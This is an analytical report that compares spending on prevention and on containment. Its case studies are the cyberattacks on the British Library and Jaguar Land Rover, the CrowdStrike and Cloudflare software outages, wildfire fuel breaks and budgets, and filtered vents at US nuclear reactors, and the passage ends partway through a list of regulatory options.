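The clearest recorded decision not to spend was about a preventive measure. In 2020 the library introduced multi-factor authentication for its cloud services but not for its on-site servers, citing practicality, cost and the effect on other projects. Staff noted the risk, and the review acknowledges that the library may have underestimated the consequences. *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says the attack escalated because an administrator's account lacked multi-factor authentication.

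The library's experience also shows that containment can cost much more than a set of backups. To recover quickly, the library would have needed to replace its aging programs years earlier. A finance director would probably have seen that as modernization and judged it by its benefit to readers, without counting the value of a faster recovery.

### Jaguar Land Rover, 2025

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) responded to an attack much as the HSE did. JLR's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2 September 2025) says that the company shut down its own systems to limit the damage, and that production and sales were severely disrupted. According to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, JLR's British factories stopped for five weeks, and the company did not expect to recover fully until January 2026.

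Shutting down every system stops the attackers, but it also stops the business. A company with working internal boundaries may be able to close one part and keep the rest open. Whether JLR could have kept its factories running this way depends on how far the intruders had got.

JLR restored some supporting systems before its production lines. On 25 September it reported that it could process more invoices, so that it could pay suppliers, and that its parts warehouse was returning to full operation, so that dealers could service customers' cars. Four days later it announced that some manufacturing would resume within days. Paying suppliers early made sense because a factory cannot restart if its suppliers have run out of money.

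The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that classifies cyberattacks, estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover attack would cost the UK £1.9bn and counted more than 5,000 affected organizations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The centre placed the attack in category 3 of 5. The attack on the retailer Marks and Spencer earlier that year was a category 2, according to TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history*.

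JLR's share of the loss is uncertain. The Independent reports that JLR would bear more than half, which implies at least £950m. Analysts quoted in Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* put losses at about £50m a week during the shutdown, or £250m over five weeks. The larger estimate may include the slow return to full production.

By the Cyber Monitoring Centre's figures, suppliers, dealers and others lost up to £950m. A measure that would have halved everyone's losses could therefore have been worth nearly twice as much to the country as to JLR. The British government guaranteed a £1.5bn loan to support JLR's suppliers. Companies that expect such help have less reason to pay for containment, though there is no sign that JLR expected it.

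### Whether insurers make companies prepare

Cyber insurance could encourage or discourage preparation. Ehrlich and Becker showed that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, so a company whose insurer will pay for the damage has less reason to limit it. An insurer can correct this by charging less to customers who can show they are able to recover.

DSIT found that 47% of British businesses had some insurance against cyberattacks, but only 10% had a dedicated policy. In the longer interviews, some organizations said that they needed a government-backed certificate called Cyber Essentials to get affordable cover. The certificate requires controls in five areas:

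- firewalls
- secure settings
- users' access
- malware protection
- software updates

These controls are mainly preventive, although restricting users' access also limits what an intruder can reach. The five areas do not include backups or recovery.

The share of large businesses with the certificate rose from 21% to 35% in a year. Insurers were only one reason, since clients also ask for it. Over the same period, the share of all businesses with a formal response plan rose only from 23% to 25%. If insurers' conditions have raised spending, they have probably raised it more on prevention than on recovery.

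Some insurers may be starting to ask for more than a signed statement. Veeam says they increasingly want evidence that a customer can recover, and 57% of its survey respondents tracked restoration tests. Akamai's survey also suggested that insurers reward segmentation. Both companies sell products that would help customers meet such conditions, and neither survey shows how much spending on recovery insurers have caused.

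One large transport company told DSIT's interviewers that it had decided against cyber insurance and was putting money into recovering faster, because it thought getting back to work quickly was worth more than a payout.

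## Software changes that reach every machine at once

Malware like NotPetya has to spread from one machine to the next, but a software company has a system that delivers its updates everywhere, and that system will deliver a faulty update just as widely. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines this way. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for websites around the world, twice knocked customers' sites offline in late 2025. Both companies already released their main software in stages to limit this kind of damage, but they sent other kinds of changes everywhere at once.

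### Testing a change and limiting its reach

Testing a change before release is prevention. Engineers run the new version on their own machines and fix the bugs they find, so they are less likely to release a faulty one. But tests never cover everything customers do. *Scaling with safety*, an article by Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues about Cloudflare's release system, acknowledges that the company's testing "will inevitably miss some software bugs".

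Containment limits how many machines those bugs reach. Companies usually contain them with a staged rollout. They release a change to their own staff, then to a few customers, then to larger and larger groups, often called rings, and watch for trouble at each stage before continuing. A Cloudflare team might require that fewer than 0.1% of requests end in a server error. If the new version fails to meet that requirement, the system restores the old one without human approval (automatic rollback). Cloudflare also replays data from past incidents to check how quickly the system would have reacted.

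If a company has 100,000 machines and updates 1% of them first, a bug that crashes machines immediately will take down 1,000 instead of all 100,000. A bug that appears only after a month, or that does a kind of harm nobody is measuring, will probably pass through every stage of the rollout.

A company can also run separate copies of a service, called cells, for different groups of customers. If one cell has a fault, the others keep working, much as dividing a network confines an intruder to one part of it.

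Another method works inside each machine. When a component receives settings it can't read, it keeps using the old ones, which engineers call "failing stale". If it has no old settings, it can either "fail open" and let traffic through unchecked, or "fail closed" and stop the traffic. A filter for unwanted bots should usually fail open, because a few extra bots do less harm than a website that is down, whereas a login check should usually fail closed, because failing open would let anyone in.

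### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called a sensor, which watches their computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sent small files of "Rapid Response Content", which described new patterns of behavior for the sensor to look for. It did not stage these files, and customers had much less control over when they arrived.

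The fault dated from a sensor version released in February 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one new feature was defined with 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The feature passed a stress test in March, and four sets of instructions that used it worked in March and April.

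On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a file that required a particular value for the 21st input. The program that checks such files was also written to expect 21 inputs, so it approved the file. The sensors tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike released the file because it trusted the March test, its checking program and the earlier successful releases, according to the preliminary review in its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). This faith in prevention was misplaced. The four earlier successes were weak evidence, because even if one release in five were faulty, four in a row would still work about 41% of the time.

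CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had been switched off, but many that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download the correction. Customers' staff had to repair these by hand, sometimes with a recovery key to unlock an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July.

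The 8.5 million figure comes from Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), which puts it at less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of the affected machines belonged to businesses that run critical services. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the failure grounded flights, forced broadcasters off air and cut off access to banking and healthcare.

A staged rollout of the July file would almost certainly have stopped the outage early, since crashing computers are easy to notice. The staged rollout of the sensor software in February had not exposed the mismatch, which did no harm until a file used the last field.

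By 6 August, 18 days after the failure, CrowdStrike had added deployment rings and waiting periods for these files and let customers choose when and where to receive them. It had also written a bounds check to stop the sensor from reading past the end of its inputs. The speed of this work suggests that CrowdStrike could have introduced staged releases earlier, although it might have struggled to assign engineers to the job in June, before the failure grounded flights and made the work urgent. CrowdStrike held $4.0bn in cash at the end of July, so it was not short of money.

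### Cloudflare's outages of November and December 2025

Cloudflare's servers sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. The company released new software first to its employees and then to growing shares of its customers, starting with those who paid nothing. But configuration changes, which alter the settings of software already running, reached 90% of its servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025).

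Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a visitor is a bot, and a configuration file lists the traits, or features, that the model considers. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every server so that the model could keep up with attackers. On 18 November, a change to a database's permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that read the file could handle at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file.

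Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. The file came out good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare (2025) says that engineers at first suspected an attack. They eventually restored service by sending out an earlier version of the file. If the software had been built to fail stale, each server would have kept using that version automatically.

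Cloudflare later said the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes. According to its log from the day, customers first saw errors at 11:28 and the main repair came about three hours later, at 14:30.

On 5 December Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a server, and React's developers rated its severity at 10.0 (TechInformed, 2025). Cloudflare's firewall needed to examine more of each request, and engineers rolled out that change gradually. They then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They did not need the tool at the time, so they switched it off using the system that changes every server within seconds.

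A change that switched off a feature exposed a bug that had been in Cloudflare's older software for years. Cloudflare (2025) says the change spread fully within about a minute and caused errors for customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident three minutes after the change began, too late to limit its spread. They had reversed it everywhere 25 minutes after it began.

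The engineers had used a "killswitch", which Cloudflare built to disable troublesome rules quickly. They had used it successfully before, but never on this type of rule. A containment tool that nobody has tried in a given situation can fail there, like a backup that nobody has tried to restore.

Both outages spread through channels that Cloudflare kept fast for the sake of protection. Luck helped limit the damage, because Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its core software to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. In November, customers on the old version saw no error pages, although their sites might have blocked real visitors as bots. In December, the new version was unaffected.

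### The "Fail Small" program

After the November outage, Cloudflare started to extend staging to configuration changes, but it had not finished when the December outage occurred 17 days later. On 19 December it announced a program called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all other work. Cloudflare planned to stage every configuration change, make its components fail more safely, and give staff better emergency access. During the outages, its own security systems had blocked engineers from tools they needed. In November, many customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page depended on a Cloudflare service that was down.

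Fail Small itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces them to the rest of the internet so that traffic can find its way. Staff used to remove prefixes by hand when customers asked. As part of Fail Small, engineers automated the job with a program that was meant to query a database for prefixes awaiting deletion. They left a value blank in the query, so the database returned every prefix, and the program began deleting them.

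An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 prefixes, a quarter of the customer-owned total. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that other customers were not affected because the program worked through the list gradually. At the same pace, it would have needed almost two and a half more hours to delete the rest. However, this was not a proper staged rollout, because the program did not check whether customers were still online before continuing.

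Recovery was slow. Some customers could restore their own prefixes through Cloudflare's website, but engineers had to rebuild the settings for about 300 prefixes. Cloudflare had not finished building a system that could quickly return everything to a known good state. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as six hours and seven minutes, although by their log the time between the first and last effects on customers was an hour less.

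Cloudflare (2026) announced on 1 May that it had completed the work, which it had aimed to finish by the end of March. Its engineers had built Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it in stages, monitors the results and reverses it if something goes wrong. Components now keep their last good settings where possible. In April more than 200 staff practiced using the new emergency access.

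Cloudflare has also begun to divide more of its services into cells. The service that runs customers' own programs has several independent copies, one of which handles only free customers. Changes reach that copy first, so a faulty change should affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system reverses it. This reduces the total harm, but free customers take more of the risk.

Cloudflare says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That seems plausible, because the fault caused errors immediately and the system monitors for errors. But configuration changes are staged only "in most cases", so some can presumably still go everywhere at once.

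### When waiting costs more than it saves

Staging takes time, and in security a delay can be expensive. Suppose a new kind of attack is breaching one of a security company's customers every hour, at a cost of $1m each time, and the company has a rule ready that blocks it. Delaying the rule four hours for staging would cost about $4m. If one rule in a thousand is bad enough to cause a $500m outage, sending it everywhere immediately has an expected cost of $0.5m, so the company should skip staging.

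For a routine rule that no customer urgently needs, the same four-hour delay costs almost nothing and saves nearly all of the $0.5m. The best policy is therefore to stage changes by default and keep a fast route for emergencies.

Few of the changes that caused these outages were urgent. CrowdStrike described its July file as part of regular operations, and Cloudflare's engineers could have left the testing tool on while they staged its removal, or paused the firewall change. The React fix was urgent, but it still went out in stages. Cloudflare concluded in December 2025 that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

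Cloudflare rebuilds the bot-detection file every five minutes, so the file can't spend hours in a staged rollout. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the software crashed when it received a bad file, since it could have kept using the old one without causing any delay.

Microsoft takes a similar approach with Defender, its competitor to CrowdStrike's security product. According to Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment*, monthly updates that may touch the kernel spend weeks in testing and then go out gradually. Updates on new threats can come several times a day, too often for that process. Microsoft keeps these updates out of the kernel, so that a mistake is less likely to crash the computer, and also releases them gradually, but over a shorter period.

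### Why the companies staged only some changes

Both companies must have known about staged rollout, because both used it. Cloudflare had also had a similar outage before, on 2 July 2019, when it released a firewall rule that used up the processing power of its servers worldwide and its service failed for 27 minutes. Graham-Cumming (2019) explained in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that software went through stages lasting hours or days, while firewall rules skipped them by design so that the company could respond quickly to threats. This rule was not urgent, since engineers were only testing it and it was not yet supposed to block anything.

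Cloudflare promised to release new firewall rules in stages from then on, with a faster route for responding to active attacks. The arithmetic above supports that policy. But the promise covered only firewall rules, and the 2025 failures came from other kinds of configuration.

Engineers may have released configuration changes everywhere at once partly because they thought configuration was safer than software. After its failure, CrowdStrike stressed that the faulty file was "configuration data" and not code. The distinction matters to programmers, but a setting that crashes a program does as much damage as a bug in the program. Speed was also a selling point for Cloudflare, whose customers liked seeing their changes take effect around the world in seconds, and its staff used the same system.

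Staging configuration also took a lot of work. Before Snapstone, each Cloudflare team that wanted to do it had to do that work itself, and few teams would have expected to cause a global outage. Building one shared system took the company more than four months of top-priority work. Cloudflare had also gone over six years without an outage that stopped most of its core traffic, so a manager could reasonably have thought the risk was low.

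That is a fair reason not to stage every change. It is a weaker defense of sending non-urgent changes to every machine at once, given what happened in 2019, or of software that crashed when it could have kept its old settings. Both look like underinvestment in containment, particularly when customers' losses are counted. CrowdStrike's standard contracts limit its liability, so its customers probably bore much of the cost of a decision they had no part in.

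Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that members of the company's program for security vendors must now release security updates gradually, to one group of machines after another, and monitor the effects. They must also test how they would respond to an incident. CrowdStrike says it meets all the new requirements. Microsoft was also preparing to let security products run outside the kernel, where a faulty update would be less likely to crash the whole machine.

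## Fuel breaks and wildfire

A wildfire spreads through unbroken vegetation much as NotPetya spread through a flat network. Land managers can break up the vegetation in advance with fuel breaks, which are strips where they thin or remove plants to slow a fire or help crews fight it. California has had fuel breaks since the 1930s, and economists now have fairly good evidence that reducing fuel pays for itself. American agencies still spend several times as much on putting fires out as on reducing fuel.

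### Prevention, containment and response in a forest

In this section, failure means a large, destructive fire. Banning campfires on a dry day and putting out small fires, such as a single burning tree, both make a large fire less likely, so they count as prevention, while fighting a large fire counts as response.

Fuel breaks are a form of containment. So are thinning, which removes small trees from dense forest, and planned burns, which clear undergrowth with a low fire in mild weather. Homeowners can clear the ground around their houses. Some of this work also prevents large fires, because a small fire is easier to put out where there is less to burn.

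People who work on wildfire usually call thinning and planned burning "prevention", so when they complain that governments neglect prevention, they mostly mean what this report calls containment.

### What a fuel break does

In tall, dry brush, flames can be too long and hot for anyone to approach. When the fire reaches a strip of short grass, the flames shrink and firefighters can fight it there. They can also burn off the vegetation on the fire's side of the strip, so that the fire runs out of fuel before it reaches them. The strip also gives them access, which matters in chaparral, the dense shrubland that covers much of southern California's hills.

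A strong wind can carry burning bark and leaves over a fuel break, sometimes more than a mile ahead of the flames. These embers start new fires on the far side, so the break achieves little unless someone is there to put them out.

In *Comparing the role of fuel breaks across southern California national forests*, Syphard, Keeley and Brennan (2011) studied 641 fires that burned in four forests between 1980 and 2007. They mapped where fires had met fuel breaks and asked firefighters who knew the fires what had happened. On average, only 23% of the fires met a break. When one did, it stopped there in 22% to 47% of cases, depending on the forest, and crossed in 29% to 65%. In the remaining cases, the break held part of the fire or helped crews control it later. Very roughly, breaks stopped at most one in ten of all the fires.

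Almost none of those fires stopped without firefighters. Syphard and colleagues found four that did in the three forests with enough cases to analyze, though the data left out the smallest fires, some of which may stop at breaks unaided. Crews' access to the break was the only factor that directly improved the result in all three forests, and regular maintenance helped partly because it preserved that access.

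Firefighting crews are scarcest in the worst fire seasons. The Colorado Sun's *The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (2026) describes a summer in which the federal government had, since 18 July, committed firefighters and aircraft at the highest level, and some requests for help still went unanswered. Fuel breaks are less effective in such a year because fewer crews are available to defend them, and more fires are likely to reach them.

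### Whether reducing fuel pays

A fire that stops at a fuel break might have stopped anyway, perhaps because the wind had dropped. Agencies tend to build fuel breaks where they expect bad fires, which can make the breaks look less effective than they are.

Strabo, Bryan and Reimer avoided both problems in *Wildfire damages and the cost-effective role of forest fuel treatments*. They studied 285 large fires in 11 western states, all of which had reached areas that the US Forest Service had thinned or burned. They divided the land around each fire's starting point into wedges, and each wedge into plots by distance from that point.

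Suppose a fire spreads north into a thinned stand 5 km from where it started and east into untouched forest. The researchers would compare how its progress changed at 5 km in each direction, allowing for weather, firefighting and the spread that a computer model predicted. Since nobody can predict exactly where a fire will start, it is largely chance which directions contain a treated area at a given distance. As a check, they found that fires spread as usual through places where the Forest Service had planned to reduce fuel but never did, so the work itself seems to have made the difference.

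A fire was 13.5 percentage points less likely to keep spreading just after it reached a treated area, but this effect had almost disappeared 2.5 km further on. Where crews were fighting the fire, the reduction was 11 to 22 points and extended for 2 km. Without crews, it was 6 points and extended for only half a kilometer. This is consistent with what Syphard and colleagues found.

The financial return depends heavily on how often fires reach treated areas. In a working draft, Strabo and colleagues estimated that treatments returned $39 for every dollar spent when a fire reached them. But managers must choose sites without knowing where fires will burn, and many treated areas don't have a fire before the plants grow back. The chance of a fire within ten years was about 25% for a small project and 70% for one above 2,400 acres. When the researchers included projects that no fire reached, the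 expected return fell to $3.73 per dollar in the version published in *Science*.

The treatments prevented $2.8bn in damage between 2017 and 2023, according to UC Davis' *Forest Fuel Treatments Reduce Wildfire Spread, Prevent $2.8 Billion in Damage*. Half of that, $1.39bn, was health costs and lost productivity from smoke, while $895m was damage to buildings and $503m was carbon emissions. If the same proportions hold for all the projects, buildings alone return about $1.20 per dollar. Because much of the smoke blows elsewhere, a county that counted only its own houses would find the work barely worthwhile. The health figures are uncertain, since the estimate of deaths avoided rose from 28 in the draft to 59 in the published version.

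The $3.73 is an average, but a government deciding whether to spend more needs to know what the next dollar would return. The next project might return less if it is in a place less likely to burn. In the draft, the largest projects returned the most, $4.88 per dollar compared with $2.69 for the smallest, so bigger projects could raise the average. The researchers left out smoke from planned burns, which would lower the return, and savings on firefighting, which would raise it. Utah Public Radio's *Prescribed burns can be ecologically beneficial. What about financially?* (2026) reports that a second study led by Strabo put those savings at $5 to $6 for each dollar spent on reducing fuel.

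In *Do Hazardous Fuel Reduction Treatments Prevent Wildfire Disasters?*, Long, Polasky and Iossifov (2026) compared communities threatened by the same fire and lying in the same direction from its starting point. A community was 9.6 to 11.6 percentage points less likely to burn if an area treated in the previous five years lay between it and the fire. The protection was stronger for houses scattered among trees and brush than for denser neighborhoods at the edge of wild land.

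The location of fuel treatments matters as much as their acreage. *Land Management Practices Associated with House Loss in Wildfires* (2012) cites a figure that 89% of fuel reduction on US federal land took place more than 2.5 km from the edge of settled areas. Strabo and colleagues estimate that a treatment that far away has almost no direct effect on a fire's spread by the time the fire reaches the houses. The treatment could still reduce smoke or stop the fire before it reaches them.

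### How putting out small fires makes large ones worse

Many western forests used to burn often, in low fires that cleared the undergrowth and left the big trees standing. In 1935 the Forest Service adopted a policy of putting out every fire by ten o'clock the next morning, and other agencies followed. The undergrowth that low fires would have burned stayed in the forest and fueled later fires.

A second effect doesn't depend on fuel. Suppose that, of 100 fires, 95 start in mild weather and 5 in a hot, dry wind. If crews put out the 95 and lose control of the 5, every large fire will be one that burned in the worst conditions.

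Crews put out mild fires more easily than intense ones, so the fires that spread tend to be the intense ones. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the "suppression bias". They measured it by simulation because people fight fires almost everywhere. They simulated thousands of fires under identical weather and fuel, changing only how hard crews tried to put them out. With the most aggressive firefighting, the share of each fire that burned severely was on average more than twice as high as with none. The rise in average severity was as large as a century of fuel build-up would cause. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody intervened.

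Aggressive firefighting still reduced the total area burned in the simulation, so these results don't mean agencies should stop fighting fires. But under this policy the burned area grew faster as the climate dried, doubling every 14 years instead of every 39. Kreider and colleagues also simulated the reverse policy, in which crews concentrate on the more intense fires and leave more of the milder ones to burn. For most levels of dryness and fuel, this made the remaining fires less severe than they were with no firefighting.

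In the worked example, prevention cut the value of containment from $2.5m a year to $1.25m. Fuel build-up can offset that reduction. If putting out small fires halves the chance of a large one, but the fuel left behind doubles the damage from $50m to $100m, the expected loss returns to $5m a year and containment is again worth $2.5m. Successful prevention is therefore a much weaker reason to spend less on containment in a forest that used to burn often.

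### Chaparral and the Los Angeles fires

The build-up argument applies to mountain pine forests and much less to chaparral. Chaparral naturally burned intensely every 30 to 130 years, and many of its shrubs can't survive fires that come much more often. People now start so many fires in southern California that the chaparral there burns too frequently. In the Cleveland National Forest near San Diego, an area equal to the whole forest burned about every 14 years during the period Syphard and colleagues studied. Preventing ignitions there protects both houses and plants.

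Fuel breaks do more ecological harm in chaparral than in pine forest. In pine forest, crews can thin the small trees and leave the old ones, which often makes the forest healthier. In chaparral, they usually strip out all the shrubs, sometimes with herbicide, and weedy grasses permanently take over. Syphard and colleagues accept that communities need some of these breaks, and recommend placing them where crews can use them to protect homes. Over 28 years, fires never reached between a quarter and a half of the break area they examined, so much of the habitat damage brought no direct benefit.

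The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 showed how little a fuel break can do in extreme wind. The Palisades and Eaton fires broke out on 7 January in the hills west and northeast of the city, during a storm of Santa Ana winds, which are dry desert winds that can exceed 30 meters a second (67 miles an hour). That night the wind grounded firefighting aircraft for a time and blew embers deep into residential streets, where burning houses ignited the houses next to them. The two fires destroyed more than 16,000 buildings and killed 31 people.

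A fuel break in the hills doesn't remove fuel from a street of wooden houses, and crews can't safely hold a line in such wind. Fire scientists had warned of this long before. Los Padres ForestWatch, a conservation group that opposes clearing chaparral, quotes an earlier report in which Keeley and colleagues wrote that in such weather even fuel breaks "will not act as barriers to fire spread".

In a neighborhood like Altadena, where the Eaton fire did most of its damage, containment has to start at the house. Owners can fit fire-resistant roofs and vents that keep embers out, and clear anything that burns from the first few feet around the walls. But these measures work poorly if the house next door is ten feet away and its owner has done nothing.

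Prevention failed as well. Federal prosecutors say the Palisades fire grew out of a small fire on 1 January that firefighters believed they had put out. It smoldered underground for six days until the wind revived it.

### What the United States spends

*U.S. Forest Service Wildfire Spending Accounts* (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026) reports that the Forest Service received about $35bn for fighting fires and preparing to fight them between the 2017 and 2026 fiscal years, and $7.7bn for reducing the risk beforehand. The $35bn paid for both putting out small fires and fighting large ones, and the accounts don't separate the two. The figures therefore show that containment gets much less than prevention and response together, but not how it compares with prevention alone.

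The president's budget request for 2027 would put all federal wildfire work into one agency, which makes the split easier to see. U.S. Department of the Interior's *U.S. Wildland Fire Service* (2026) gives these amounts:

| Purpose | 2027 request |
|---|---|
| Emergency reserve for firefighting | $2.95bn |
| Keeping crews and equipment ready | $1.57bn |
| Firefighting operations | $1.39bn |
| Reducing fuel | $0.83bn |

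Agencies may not need the whole reserve in a quiet year, but even without it, firefighting and readiness would get more than three times as much as fuel reduction. *Evaluating fuelbreak strategies for compartmentalizing a fire-prone forest landscape in Alberta, Canada* cites a Forest Service estimate that adequate fuel reduction would cost $5bn to $6bn a year in high-priority areas alone. The Forest Service has an interest in making its needs look large. It also hasn't always spent fuel-reduction money well, since its inspector general found in 2024 that it had passed over some projects that scored higher on its own criteria. But the present budget would look sufficient only if the estimate were several times too high.

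California has a similar imbalance. Cal Fire, the state's fire agency, had a base wildfire protection budget of about $3bn in 2023–24. In November 2024, voters approved a bond that set aside $1.5bn for wildfire and forest resilience, to be spread over several years.

The Forest Service treated 35% fewer acres in 2025 than in 2024, a drop of nearly 1.5 million acres, according to an analysis by the Center for Western Priorities, a campaign group, that Juhlin (2026) reports in *Forest Service fuel treatments dropped by 35% in 2025*. In OPB's *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead* (2026), the agency blamed unsuitable conditions for burning in the Southeast and said that its staff had been busy fighting fires. It had also lost 16% of its workforce by the summer of 2025, as the administration cut the size of government. When the same staff fight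 fires and treat land, a bad fire season leaves fewer of them to do the treatment that would make later seasons easier.

The administration is also reorganizing the work. In January 2026 the Interior Department merged its own fire programs into a new US Wildland Fire Service, and the administration wants to add the Forest Service's programs. Congress left that merger out of the 2026 budget and ordered a study of it. A House bill in May also kept the two agencies' funding separate, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Subcommittee Passes Wildfire Funding Bill* (2026). In October the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, said she was going "full-bore ahead" with a wider overhaul of the Forest Service that includes the transfer, although a federal judge had blocked it, according to the Associated Press's *USDA pushes forward with Forest Service overhaul, wildfire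 role shift* (2026). The overhaul would also close research stations. A third of the research offices that the Forest Service was considering closing in July worked on adapting to climate change and preventing wildfires, according to Colman's *Forest Service overhaul puts wildfire science on chopping block* (2026).

Both agencies now pursue "full suppression" of every new fire. Officials told The Colorado Sun that this protects firefighters and communities in an unusually hot, dry summer. This reasoning makes sense for any single fire in July 2026, when a mild fire could quickly have become dangerous. Applied every year, though, the policy would leave more fuel in the forests. *As wildfires rage, California braces for Trump's firefighting overhaul* (CalMatters, 2026) quotes scientists who warn of risks to forest health. More thinning and burning could offset this, but only if the agencies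 did more than they did before 2025.

### Who pays, and who gets the blame

The federal government pays much of the cost of fighting wildfires, while local governments decide where people may build. *Moral Hazard, Wildfires, and the Economic Incidence of Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2019) explains that federal agencies pay directly for fires on their own land and reimburse states and localities for 75% of the cost of fighting qualifying large fires elsewhere. For homes in the riskiest places, the expected future cost of this protection exceeds 20% of the home's value, or $100,000 for a $500,000 house, and the owner pays almost none of it.

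A homeowner who expects firefighters to defend the house for free has less reason to clear the brush around it, and a county has less reason to require it. The federal government offers grants for reducing risk, but a community has to apply for them before a fire. Disaster relief may further weaken the incentive to prepare, particularly if voters reward relief more than preparation.

Federal managers have their own reasons to prefer firefighting to thinning. A crew that saves a town appears on the evening news, but nobody can identify a house that survived because of thinning done five years earlier. Agencies may spend the emergency reserve only on fighting fires, so even if a dollar of thinning saves $5 in firefighting costs, the manager of the thinning program can't use the savings.

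Planned burning also carries personal risk for the officials who approve it. When smoke drifts over a town, residents know whom to blame because an official chose the day. Air-quality regulators can refuse permission for a burn, even though a wildfire usually produces far more smoke. A burn can also escape. In 2022, two fires that Forest Service crews had set deliberately in New Mexico escaped and merged into the largest wildfire in the state's history. The agency then suspended planned burning nationwide for about three months. By contrast, a manager who cancels a burn is unlikely to face an inquiry if the same forest burns in a wildfire ten years later.

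Public attention also tends to follow the last fire. Baylis and Boomhower cite studies showing that house prices near wild land fall after a nearby fire, which suggests buyers had overlooked the danger. If agencies follow public attention, they will thin the forest around a town that has just had a fire, where much of the fuel is already gone, before the forest around a town that hasn't had one in fifty years.

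Baylis and Boomhower suggest charging new homes a fee based on the expected cost of defending them. The fee would make builders and local councils consider the cost before choosing a site, but it would do nothing about the houses already there.

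## Filtered vents at nuclear power plants

The nuclear industry spends heavily on containment. Every American power reactor sits inside a strong steel or concrete shell, built mainly to hold in radioactive material after an accident that most reactors will never have. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered whether 31 reactors with small shells should also have filters, at about $15m each. Its staff recommended the filters, but its commissioners did not order them, and the NRC dropped the idea in 2015. Most other countries with similar reactors chose to fit filters. The NRC's staff published their calculations, so outsiders can check whether the filters would have been worth the money.

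### Layers of protection

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so operators have to keep pumping water over it. If the pumps stop for long enough, the water boils away and the core, which holds the fuel, melts. Nuclear safety therefore starts with keeping the core cool. If that fails, the containment structure, a shell around the reactor, holds in what escapes from the fuel. If the structure leaks, the authorities evacuate people under plans made in advance.

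The NRC's *Evaluation of Options* (2012) notes that evacuation protects people's health but cannot save their land, homes or businesses. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a reactor core was badly damaged and hydrogen burned inside the containment structure, but the structure held and very little radioactive material escaped.

### Why some reactors need a vent

The 31 reactors are boiling-water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containment structures. These structures can be small because pipes carry steam from an accident into a large pool of water, which condenses it. But if cooling fails for a long time, the pool heats up and the damaged fuel gives off hydrogen, so the pressure keeps rising. Operators may then have to vent some gas to keep the structure from bursting.

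An NRC study of one Mark I plant estimated that the containment would fail in about 75% of core meltdowns. The NRC had accepted this partly because boiling-water reactors have more ways to pump water into the core, which makes a meltdown less likely. It estimated that their overall risk of a large release was similar to that of other designs.

In the expected-loss formula, good prevention lowers the value of containment. That reasoning is safe only if whatever defeats the prevention leaves the containment working. But a long power cut can disable many of the pumps and also make the vents hard to open.

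In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors were damaged. Operators could not work the vents properly. Doug True, an engineering executive quoted in Power Magazine, blamed both delays in the decision to open them and difficulty with the valves. The high pressure made it harder to pump in water, and hydrogen leaked out and exploded, destroying three reactor buildings. Evacuation limited the immediate danger to the public, but the accident contaminated large areas of land.

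A filter cleans the gas on its way out of the vent. In a wet filter, the gas bubbles through a tank of water, which traps most of the radioactive particles. A dry filter catches them in material such as metal fibers. Some radioactive gases, such as xenon, pass through both kinds, but unlike cesium, they disperse without settling on the ground. The pool inside the reactor's containment structure also traps particles if the gas passes through it first, though how many depends on the accident.

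### The staff's calculation

In March 2012 the NRC ordered all 31 reactors to have reliable vents. These were meant to relieve pressure before the core melted, and the order did not require them to work afterward, in much greater heat and radiation. In November 2012 the staff sent the commissioners a paper, SECY-12-0157, with four options:

- do nothing more
- make the vents strong enough to work after a meltdown, for about $2m per reactor
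- add a filter as well, for about $15m
- set a standard for reducing releases and let each plant decide how to meet it

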